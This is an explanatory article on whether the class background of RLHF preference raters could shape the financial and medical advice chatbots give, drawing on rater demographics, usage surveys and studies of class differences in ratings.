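# The class background of preference raters and the advice AI models give

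## How does a rater's choice shape a model's advice, and where could class enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to adjust the chat model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and developers still use it as one part of turning a program that continues text into an assistant that gives advice.

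The people who do the judging are called raters, annotators or labelers. Their incomes, degrees, jobs and debts may be quite different from those of the people who later ask the model what to do about a rent increase or a broken boiler. A rater who has never run out of money before payday could have a different idea of sensible advice from someone who runs out every month, and the model could learn the rater's idea. But the two might mostly agree, or training might remove the difference.

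Few researchers have studied social class in language technology. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology papers, for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "income". They got 78 hits, only about 20 of which did more than mention the subject in passing. Three had collected data on people's social position but left it out of the analysis.

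### A $600 repair, nine days before payday

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chat model that she has $140 to last the nine days until payday. Her car needs a $600 repair, and she will lose her job without it. The model produces two answers. Answer A advises her to build an emergency fund and put the repair on an interest-free credit card. Answer B ranks ways to get to work and raise the money this week: a lift from a coworker, payment to the garage in instalments, and an advance on wages.

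She is $460 short before buying any food. The emergency fund is good advice for the next breakdown, but the card would deal with this one if she has such a card or can get one in time.

Her situation is common enough. According to the US Federal Reserve's survey *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 30% of American adults had a major vehicle repair or replacement in the previous twelve months. Among adults with family incomes under $50,000, 61% could not have covered a $500 expense from savings alone. Credit cards were held by 97% of adults with incomes of $100,000 or more, but only 46% of those with incomes below $25,000. Answer A therefore assumes the reader has a credit card, which most people in the lower bracket do not. A rater from the higher bracket, where almost everybody has one, could miss that assumption.

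B is not necessarily the right answer. If the user has good credit, the card may be her cheapest option, and B won't help if her employer refuses advances and her coworkers live across town. The pair is useful because two careful people could disagree about it, and their disagreement might depend on what each has had to do to get through a bad week.

### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it replies like an assistant. Next, they collect human choices and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they use the second model's predictions to improve the assistant.

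The middle step uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the rater preferred. Raters often mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has an even number of points, and then reduced each mark to a choice of A or B for training. The training record is therefore the same whether a rater finds A slightly more polished or finds B useless. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. A rater who thinks both replies to the car owner miss the point still has to pick one, and the training data doesn't record a reservation such as "A is fine if she already has a card".

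The choice isn't always purely personal, either. Raters often follow an external rubric, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges in place of a person.

The predictor is the reward model. Developers usually build it from the assistant of the first step, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

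P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to pick A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. A high score means that raters like these would probably choose this answer over lower-scoring ones, not necessarily that it is a better answer.

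To fit the reward model, the training program computes a penalty for each pair, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and about 2.1 if it was 12%. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Suppose that 100 raters see the two car-repair answers and 70 choose A. For that pair alone, the average penalty is smallest when A scores about 0.85 higher than B, because the formula converts that gap to a 70% probability of choosing A.

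The 30 raters who chose B narrowed the gap between the two scores without changing their order. The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it contains no information about who those raters were. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that the standard method assumes each pair has one stable probability of being preferred and treats disagreement among raters as noise around it. They instead regard a preference label as a "situated record of comparative judgment". They focus on the rater's state at work, such as strain or flagging attention, and offer its influence as a hypothesis that still needs testing. But their algebra does not depend on the cause. If choices vary with some feature of the raters, the reward model fits an average over whatever mixture of raters the developer hired.

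In the last step, the chat model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want and optimizing for it too strongly makes the model worse. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, a technique called direct preference optimization. Either way, the raters' choices helped shape the model that answers the car owner, even though no rater has seen that answer.

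How much raters' choices shape a model depends on the task. In mathematics, a program can often check the result, and developers now train models heavily on tasks that can be checked this way. Raters' opinions probably count most in advice that no program can check, such as whether a person with $140 should try for a wage advance before a loan.

### What a rater's class consists of

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in income, wealth, education and occupation, or where they place themselves on a social ladder. "Class" is a looser word for much the same ranking, though some definitions also include friends and tastes. For example, the Great British Class Survey, which sorted Britons into seven classes, included questions about people's social contacts and whether they went to the theatre or to football.

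Income, education, occupation and wealth measure different parts of class. Income is the most direct measure of a person's access to goods and services, according to Cercas Curry and colleagues. Education leads to better-paid and more prestigious jobs, and occupation is a strong sign of prestige. Wealth is what a household has accumulated, and it can cushion a temporary loss of income, as Braveman, Cubbin and colleagues point out in *Socioeconomic Status in Health Research*. For the car owner, wealth is almost all that matters, because $600 in savings would reduce her problem to a nuisance, whatever her salary.

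The MacArthur ladder is a standard instrument for measuring where people place themselves in society. In the version supplied by SPARQTools' *MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status* (2022), the ladder represents the United States. People with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs are at the top, and people with the least money, the least education and the least respected jobs, or no job, are at the bottom. Respondents mark the rung where they think they stand, which is scored from 1 to 10.

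These measures can give conflicting results for the same person. *An Experimental Test of What Socioeconomic Status is* gives the example of a therapist with a master's degree who makes $50,000 a year and a nuclear reactor operator with a high-school equivalency diploma who makes $100,000. Which of them has the higher SES depends on whether it is measured by education or income. Such people are not rare. In the five American health surveys that Braveman and colleagues analyzed, the overall correlation between income and education levels ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, where 1 would mean that both put everyone in the same order. Wealth can also differ widely among households with similar incomes. In the poorest fifth of households by income, those headed by white Americans had on average more than 400 times the wealth of those headed by Black Americans.

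The ladder tracks income and education even less closely. Tan, Kraus and colleagues, in *The Association Between Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Subjective Well-Being*, pooled 357 studies with 2.35 million participants and found a correlation of 0.32 between objective measures (income and education) and subjective ones. They suggest several reasons why the correlation isn't higher. Some people judge rank by money and others by schooling. Graduates of an elite college may place themselves higher because of its name. The same salary feels different to someone moving up than to someone moving down. Mood also affects the answer.

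Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this confusion. The study with the therapist and the reactor operator asked 284 laypeople and academic experts which of two people described to them had the higher SES. Income influenced both groups' answers most, and the study recommends measuring SES by income alone or giving income three quarters of the weight. *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, a review of twenty years of psychological research, counted 147 different measures and found that 79.6% of articles never defined the concept. It recommends studying particular socioeconomic conditions instead of one overall rank. The review's approach seems more useful for questions about advice, because a rater's choice between A and B might depend on whether they have ever had to choose between a repair bill and groceries, rather than on how laypeople and experts would rank them.

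A hypothetical rater has a master's degree, earns $28,000 a year from part-time work, has $200 in the bank, and places herself on the sixth rung because her parents were both teachers. A dataset that records only education would put her in the same category as surgeons and lawyers. Among American adults with at least a bachelor's degree, 86% told the Federal Reserve that they were doing okay financially or living comfortably, while about one in seven did not.

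Socioeconomic distance is the difference in SES between the people who rate answers and the people who ask for advice. This rater and the car owner differ little in money but may differ widely in education, so a claim that raters are "better off" than users means little unless it specifies the measure. Users can also have the higher SES, as when a rater on a low wage judges answers for an executive who asks about tax on stock options.

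### Four links from a rater's class to a user's advice

For the class of raters to shape the advice that users get, four things have to be true:

1. Raters differ from users in SES.
2. Class changes ratings, so that people of different SES who see the same two answers tend to choose differently.
3. Training preserves the difference, through the reward model and into the chat model.
4. The difference shows in the advice.

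The makeup of a rater pool (all the raters behind one dataset) can change which answer a reward model scores higher. In a hypothetical pool, 80% of raters are comfortably off, and three quarters of them prefer answer A. The other 20% have been broke within the past year, and 30% of them prefer A. Overall, 66% of the choices go to A, so the reward model learns to score A higher. If the recently broke made up 80% of the pool instead, A's share would fall to 39% and the model would learn to score B higher, even though the preferences within each group stayed the same. But if both groups liked A equally, changing the mix would make no difference, so a lopsided pool doesn't show that class affects the model's advice without evidence that class affects ratings.

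Even a real split of opinion may not affect the trained model, because a reward model learns from a whole dataset and choices about broken cars may be a tiny part of it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish scattered errors, which tend to average out as labels accumulate, from a persistent lean in one direction, which can remain. Whether class produces such a lean would need to be measured.

The effect of raters' scores on advice is uncertain for another reason. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters might then affect how warmly the model addresses the car owner but not what it suggests. The car owner has also told the model that she has $140, and a capable model may work from that figure whatever the raters liked. If it still recommends the emergency fund, the raters are only one possible cause,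 since the model was trained on a great deal of written financial advice before any rater saw its answers.

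## Who rates model answers, and who asks for advice?

No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of raters' and users' SES, although it should be easy to ask both groups about their money and schooling. Developers' papers from 2020 to 2022 described small groups of raters, and developers have released very little since. The evidence on raters therefore comes from those papers, a survey co-run by a union, and press reports about hiring, while the evidence on users comes from other surveys with different measures.

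### Mostly graduates

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of OpenAI's raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The raters varied in nationality, age and educational background, but leaned towards white Americans. The researchers argued that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the raters behind InstructGPT. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, seven had a master's degree, ten had an undergraduate degree, and two had finished high school. Roughly three quarters of respondents were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans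 17%. The published results don't include income.

OpenAI also chose these people partly because they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared those rankings with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. A candidate with an unusual idea of good advice could fail that test whatever her income. The test removed some of the people who would have disagreed, so those who passed might rate alike despite different backgrounds. In the final evaluations, OpenAI instructed raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves. A rater with savings and a rater without any could prefer different answers about the $600 car repair, but such cases were rare because only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice.

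Anthropic's early raters had similar schooling but lived in the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) relied on a core group of around 30, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers held a "Masters" badge, which marks a good work record rather than a degree. The researchers let the raters use their common sense to decide what counted as helpful. More than 70% of the workers in Anthropic's demographic survey had an undergraduate or master's degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what the developers of six model families disclose about this kind of training.

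In a related project, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke models into harmful answers and trained a reward model on their choices. Those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could make at least $15 an hour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about two thirds of the 115 workers who filled in a survey had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census figures it cites. PRISM, an open research dataset of ratings, also skews towards the educated.

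Some raters do far more work than others, so head counts can be misleading. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks in the red-teaming project. In Anthropic's core group, the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons, although the Upwork group was about the same size. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the most prolific workers were the ones with degrees.

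### Good degrees, poor pay

A rater with a degree may still have a low income. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) describes research from 2010 that found Americans on Mechanical Turk had more education than the general population but lower incomes.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, provides more recent figures on American raters' finances. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting time. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health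 insurance for people on low incomes. Sixty-three percent often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 22% had been homeless because they could not afford housing.

One respondent, who rates data in Texas for the contractor GlobalLogic, can't afford both rent and a car and relies on family for unexpected expenses such as medical visits. That rater would probably see immediately what is wrong with telling the car owner to build an emergency fund.

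The percentages may overstate hardship among American data workers. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and passed it around workers' networks, so people with grievances had more reason to answer. Only some respondents compared model answers, while others moderated social media, checked facts or rated search results. The $15 hourly wage also doesn't measure household income, since 55% of respondents had at least one other job, and it doesn't reflect a spouse's salary or a paid-off house.

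The interviews do show that highly qualified workers can be poorly paid. A former nonprofit fundraiser with a master's degree and 15 years of experience had moved in with her parents to make ends meet after neck injuries. Another worker, who had a PhD, said that a company recruited biology experts and then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. The pattern also appears in Europe. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team got more than 5,000 responses to a short survey on European data-work platforms. Many of the workers, including migrants and people caring for relatives, were highly educated but had a weak position in the job market.

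Raters may also have too little time to draw on their own experience. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One fact-checker had five minutes per task. Even a poor rater with so little time may not consider whether the car owner has a credit card.

### Experts at $150 an hour

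By 2026, AI developers were also hiring much better-paid people. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists now train and evaluate models through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, some for $150 an hour or more. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, less than one hour's pay at $150, so most of these contractors must work very short days or earn far less than the advertised top rates.

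A professional rater does not necessarily have a secure income either. Bianet describes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate answers in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees struggling to find work. The expert market also overlaps with the low-paid one, since Mercor and DataAnnotation, another broker Bianet names, are both among the employers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey.

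If lawyers judged only legal answers, hiring them would make little difference to the advice the car owner gets. But no developer seems to have said who judges answers to everyday questions about money, and the account of the worker with the PhD suggests that experts don't always rate only answers in their own field.

### What developers leave out

*Decoding Alignment* (August 2025) found most of its details about raters in the early papers. OpenAI published nothing more about who its raters were or how it selected them for GPT-4 and later models. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentions only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it was unclear whether those included preference ratings. Its list did not include income or education. Meta gave no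 demographics for Llama, but it described tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style for people who wrote example answers for Llama 2. If Meta used similar tests to choose raters, they would probably have favored people with more schooling. Alibaba disclosed nothing about hiring for Qwen.

It is also unclear how much of the judging people still do. Meta reported that models generated most of the data used to refine Llama 3, and Anthropic has used AI feedback, guided by a written list of principles, since its early Claude models. Any claim about the class of a current chatbot's raters is therefore inferred from the labor market, which includes both the rater in Texas and the investment banker.

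### Who uses chatbots, and for what

People who use AI aren't a cross-section of the public either. Sai Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University analyzed the answers of 10,087 American adults in a nationally representative panel run by the Pew Research Center. According to the publisher's announcement, *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, people with more education or income were more likely to use AI, and use was more closely linked to education than to income. The study covers AI in general, including tools built into other products, so it is only a rough guide to who asks chatbots for advice.

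*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) focuses mainly on chatbots. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, nearly all in Britain and the United States, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants placed themselves on the ten-rung MacArthur ladder "in terms of wealth", which is narrower than the standard wording about money, education and jobs. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. Their main round of 501 people included too many from the middle, so they recruited 380 more from the two ends of the ladder.

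Lower-class participants used chatbots less often. They were about as likely as everyone else to have a smartphone, but less likely to have daily access to a laptop or tablet. Middle- and upper-class participants used chatbots more for work and study, and for tasks such as writing, coding, mathematics and data analysis. Lower-class participants tended to use them for entertainment, brainstorming, general-knowledge questions and conversation.

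Bassignana and colleagues note that many of the tasks higher classes favor can be tested against a correct answer, while the tasks the lower class favors have to be judged more by people's preferences. If that is true in training as well as in testing, raters' tastes matter most for the kinds of help that poorer people tend to ask for.

The participants also supplied 6,482 prompts from their own past chats. All three classes asked about mental health, medical problems, jobs and money, but often from different positions.

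| | Lower (rungs 1–3) | Middle (rungs 4–7) | Upper (rungs 8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness of words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or "thanks" | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Example request about money | Ways to bring down a debt | Advice on setting up a small firm | How many years to keep money invested |
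| Example request about work | An application letter to a restaurant | An application letter for a junior accounting post | Tips on leading a team |

The difference in length between the lower and upper classes is statistically significant, as is the tiny difference in concreteness between the upper class and the others. The difference in the use of "hello" and "thank you" was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents it as a sign that poorer users treat chatbots more like people. The contrast in subjects comes from sorting the prompts into topics and reading them, so it shows what some people asked but not how common each kind of question is.

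The sample has other weaknesses. Participants earned about £9 an hour, and someone who takes surveys for that pay may not be rich even if they mark the eighth rung. Some participants may have asked a chatbot to invent their prompts. Prolific is also one of the employers in the American data workers' survey, so the study recruited its users from a site where some data workers find work.

Low income doesn't necessarily keep people away from chatbots. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (Kim, 2026) draws on interviews with 55 low-income, first-generation college students at Harvard, Tufts and two public colleges in New York. The vast majority used chatbots, mostly for coursework and job applications, but only two mentioned more advanced tools such as coding agents. Money and time were among the obstacles. One student said, "I gotta go work now. I don't have time to think about AI."

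These students are also hard to place on a single scale. A Harvard student from a poor family may have more education but much less money than the rater who judges answers to her questions about rent.

### Compared with which users?

If chatbot use rises with education, as AI use in general does, comparing raters with the whole population exaggerates how much they differ from the average user. Suppose that 33 of every 100 adults have a degree, and that half of them use a chatbot, compared with a quarter of the other 67. Graduates would then make up about half of all users. If each graduate user also sent twice as many messages as each non-graduate user, graduates would send about two thirds of all messages. About two thirds of Anthropic's red team had degrees. In a rater pool like that, the share of graduates would be twice the public's, but almost the same as the share of messages that graduates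 send.

The usage rates in this example are invented, but the example shows why the claim that "raters are more educated than users" needs a benchmark. It also shows that a pool of raters can match the average message and still differ greatly from a particular user. If the car owner left school at 18, most of those raters would have more education than she does.

Looking at income instead of education could give the opposite result. Nobody knows chatbot users' average income well enough to compare it with the $15 an hour that the American data workers earn, but if use rises with income, many of those workers are probably poorer than the typical user. Their pay may be close to the car owner's even though their education differs from hers. If a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on having been short of money, comparing degrees would overstate how much the raters differ from her.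 But if schooling shapes ideas of sensible advice, the raters would still differ from her despite their low pay.

### A rater in Texas and a rater in Manila

Whether pay counts as low depends on the country. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* reports that data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earn less than $2 an hour. That figure covers people who generate and label many kinds of data, so it may not apply to those who compare chatbot answers. Seventeen of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the company paid them fairly, and most of the 19 were from outside the United States.

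AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. Their evidence on insecurity, unpaid waiting and disturbing material supports the comparison. But a rater on $15 an hour can buy far more than one on $2, even though $2 goes further in many countries than in Texas.

A hypothetical rater in Manila has a university degree and earns $6 an hour. That is less than half the median in the American survey, but it might pay for a comfortable life there and put her on the seventh rung of a social ladder for the Philippines. She could be poorer in dollars than the car owner and still rank higher within her own society. She may also never have dealt with an American garage that takes payment in instalments, or an employer that advances wages. The Texas rater who can't afford a car is more likely to know which of those suggestions would work.

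Hiring more people in poorer countries could therefore lower a pool's average pay without adding anyone who has been poor in America. A dataset can distinguish these two raters only if it records each rater's country and how their income compares with other people's there.

It would also need to ask about the past, because present income can hide a rater's class background. A banker who grew up in a household that regularly ran out of money may recognize the car owner's week from childhood, while a laid-off executive now earning $15 an hour may be going through one for the first time. Bassignana and colleagues asked chatbot users about their parents' education and occupations. The published tables for InstructGPT's raters and Anthropic's red team include neither.

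## Do people from different classes rate the same answer differently?

People from different classes rate the same answer differently on some tasks, particularly when researchers compare them by education. But few rating studies record class, and most of those that do ask people to rate emails, moral dilemmas or dangerous requests instead of advice. No study appears to have shown a pair like the two car-repair answers to people with and without money. A study of medical advice in India came closest, and it also found the largest gap.

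### Antibiotics or rest

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, recruited people on a campus in Bangalore whose staff ranged from researchers and engineers to drivers and kitchen workers. In the first round, 50 participants had no schooling beyond grade 12 and 50 had at least a bachelor's degree. They compared pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache, and said which chatbot's advice they would accept. Both chatbots reached the same diagnosis, but one recommended what clinical guidelines advise, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended what Indian patients often get despite the guidelines: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrheal drug for the child and an injection for the headache.

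Among graduates, 64% chose the guideline advice for at least two of the three complaints, compared with 28% among the less educated. The gap is 0.78 standard deviations (Cohen's d), just below the 0.8 conventionally considered large. With a gap this size, the mix of raters could determine which answer a reward model scores higher. If graduates like these outnumbered less educated raters four to one, about 57% of the pool would favor the guideline advice. If the proportions were reversed, about 35% would.

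Medical knowledge explains only part of people's choices. Only two of the 100 participants mentioned that antibiotics don't work against viruses as a reason for choosing the guideline advice. Several participants felt that advice to rest was no treatment at all, and one asked, "why would I take time from work and go to the doctor?" In a second round with 100 new people, the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice, but the gap between the education groups was almost as large as before, at 0.74 standard deviations.

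Since the guideline advice was medically better, hiring more of the less educated raters would have pushed a model toward worse medical advice. A class difference in ratings doesn't show whose preference a developer should follow. There is no such guideline for the car-repair answers, so neither group would be clearly wrong.

The participants were volunteers from one campus, where education probably goes together with job, pay and language. The study can't separate these factors. Participants also chose advice for themselves, whereas OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to imagine doing so only in borderline cases.

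### Everyday rules and office emails

Advice about daily life depends on ideas of what people ought to do. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", in response to situations from Reddit, short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Of the 137 workers, 47% considered themselves middle class and 41% working class.

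For 400 of the rules, the researchers collected judgments from 50 workers per rule. Workers' class had no significant association with any of the four measures in the published table, although the accompanying text mentions a small association. Workers with higher incomes gave slightly lower estimates of how many people would agree with a rule (coefficient −0.027). The coefficients for education were between 0.022 and 0.037 on three measures, while those for gender reached 0.104.

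These results are limited evidence that class hardly affects ideas of proper behavior, because three of the four measures didn't record the workers' own opinions. For two of them, workers estimated how many people would agree with a rule or with its judgment of an action. For another, they recorded how good or bad the rule made the action sound, whatever they thought themselves. A working-class and a middle-class rater could give identical answers to all three and still disagree about the rule. For the fourth measure, on cultural pressure, workers reported what they and people they knew felt, and their answers showed no link with class, income or education.

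*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) asked raters for their personal impressions. For one part of its dataset, POPQUORN, 506 American raters scored the politeness of emails from 1 to 5, imagining that a colleague had sent them. The emails were originals from the energy company Enron and politer rewrites of them. Across 25,042 ratings, people with a college degree scored the same email 0.145 points lower than people with a high-school education, and people with a graduate degree scored it 0.135 points lower. The college gap is about what would result if one college graduate in seven took a point off each email. The difference between the originals and the rewrites was over five times as large, with average scores of 2.8 and 3.6.

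Pei and Jurgens suggest that people of different status may view the same message differently, but they measured education rather than status. In a separate task, education had no significant effect on how offensive 262 raters found Reddit comments.

Even the politeness result is less certain than it looks. Each rater scored about 50 emails, and someone who is strict about one email will probably be strict about the next. Fifty ratings from one graduate are therefore weaker evidence about graduates in general than one rating from each of 50 graduates. Pei and Jurgens's analysis allowed for some emails being more polite than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others.

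In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the POPQUORN analysis of offensiveness with a separate baseline for each rater. The estimated differences between demographic groups barely changed, but their standard errors, which measure uncertainty, grew by a factor of about 3.5. As a result, none of the previously significant effects remained statistically significant.

Maurer and colleagues didn't reanalyze the politeness ratings. If the standard errors there grew by the same factor, the effect of a college degree would drop from 9.4 standard errors from zero to about 2.6, which is still statistically significant. The effect of a graduate degree would drop from 6.8 to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold. The analysis in *Social Chemistry 101* seems to have the same weakness, because it adjusts for the rule or action but apparently not for the worker.

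### Four people and a thousand dilemmas

Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024), in *Born With a Silver Spoon?*, chose raters for their class. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 dilemmas in which a poor person does something illegal or questionable. In one, a mother steals nutritional supplements for her malnourished child, and the pharmacist catches her. Four raters decided who was in the wrong in each dilemma. Two had grown up in well-off families and earned more than $200,000 a year. The other two had grown up in poor families and earned less than $40,000.

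The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.781 for the richer pair and 0.793 for the poorer pair, but only 0.141 between the pairs.

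The richer pair blamed the other party, such as the pharmacist, in 46.67% of cases, and the poorer pair did so in 36.30%. At those rates, the two pairs would agree by chance on about 51% of the dilemmas. A kappa of 0.141 therefore means that the two pairs agreed on about 58%, while the two people within each pair agreed on about 90%. The raters from richer families also took the poor person's side more often, the opposite of what you might expect if richer people simply had less sympathy for the poor.

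Four people can't represent two classes. Having them judge more dilemmas gives a better picture of these four, but the sample from each class is still two people. Suppose class made no difference, and half of all people were strict about such cases and half lenient. If researchers picked two people from rich families and two from poor ones at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that both people in one pair were strict and both in the other were lenient. A shared religion or profession within each pair could make such a split more likely.

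Singh and colleagues also tested seven language models on the dilemmas, using synonyms to expand the set to 3,000. They concluded that most of the models could not empathize with poor people. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in only 157 cases, while the much smaller Yi-6B did so in 1,883.

GPT-4's answers matched 64.7% of the poorer pair's labels and 57.5% of the richer pair's. A program that always blamed the poor person would have shown an even larger gap, matching about 64% and 53%, because the poorer raters blamed that person more often than the richer raters did. The gap is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4's views were closer to those of the poor. No model's kappa with either pair exceeded 0.105, so the models' answers barely followed either pair's judgments. The models are also several generations old, and deciding whether a thief or a pharmacist is in the wrong is quite different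 from judging whether a tenant has received useful advice.

### Larger samples, but different questions

AI safety research has produced much larger sets of ratings, but they usually cover whether a text is harmful rather than useful. In the best-known part of the DICES dataset, 123 American raters judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. According to *GRASP* (2023), the DICES project aimed for roughly equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and race. It didn't balance the groups by class. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) included education in its statistical models of safety ratings, alongside race, gender and age, but education alone can't show whether having more money affects how people rate.

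In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recorded the income and education of 100 Americans and asked them to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100. More educated raters gave lower ratings, while the statistical procedure did not select income as a predictor. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. All the raters' traits together, including their values and politics, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

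Li and colleagues point out that raters' traits could not have explained much of the variation in ratings, because most of it was between requests. The finding on education also has the same problem as POPQUORN's. The model had a baseline for each request but not for each rater, so the finding may look more certain than 15,000 ratings from only 100 people can justify.

The analysis by Maurer and colleagues covers far more people. In a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 raters, neither education nor income had a clear effect on its own. In another dataset, 4,309 raters from several countries judged how toxic online comments were and reported their perceived socioeconomic status (SES). When the researchers split these raters in half, they found no effect of perceived SES alone that appeared in both halves. It did matter in combination with other traits among raters in Egypt and China. The method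 shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero, so it could have missed modest class differences in both datasets.

A weak effect on ratings of toxicity doesn't imply a weak effect on ratings of advice. A rater who has negotiated with a garage could judge answer B differently from one who hasn't, whereas recognizing a slur doesn't require that kind of experience. The Bangalore study involved practical choices like this one, which may be why it found a larger gap. But it had only 100 people in each round, so its estimate is less precise.

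### Age, race, politics and country

Even a reliable difference between education groups could be caused by something other than education, such as age. In the POPQUORN politeness ratings, people aged 50 to 54 gave scores 0.305 points higher than the youngest group, twice the gap associated with a college degree. If most raters without degrees were in their early fifties and most with degrees were under 25, the two education groups would differ by about 0.3 points even if education had no effect.

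Pei and Jurgens adjusted for age, race and gender, but not for politics or income. Politics could matter, since Li and colleagues found that liberal raters, like more educated ones, gave lower harm ratings. If the graduates in a sample are mostly liberal and the analysis leaves out politics, some of the effect of politics will look like an effect of education.

Adjusting for more traits can also hide a real class difference. Black raters in POPQUORN gave higher politeness scores than Asian or white raters with the same education. Some of this difference might come from wealth, since Black American households have much less wealth on average than white ones. An analysis that adjusts for race but doesn't measure wealth would attribute all of it to race.

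Which preferences differ by class depends on the country. The less educated participants in Bangalore preferred treatments that many Indian doctors prescribe. In a country where doctors rarely give injections for headaches, the same difference in schooling might not affect whether people prefer them.

### Would raters give the same answer twice?

A rating may not express a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared each rater's scores for very similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms, and counted a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a broader count of almost 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

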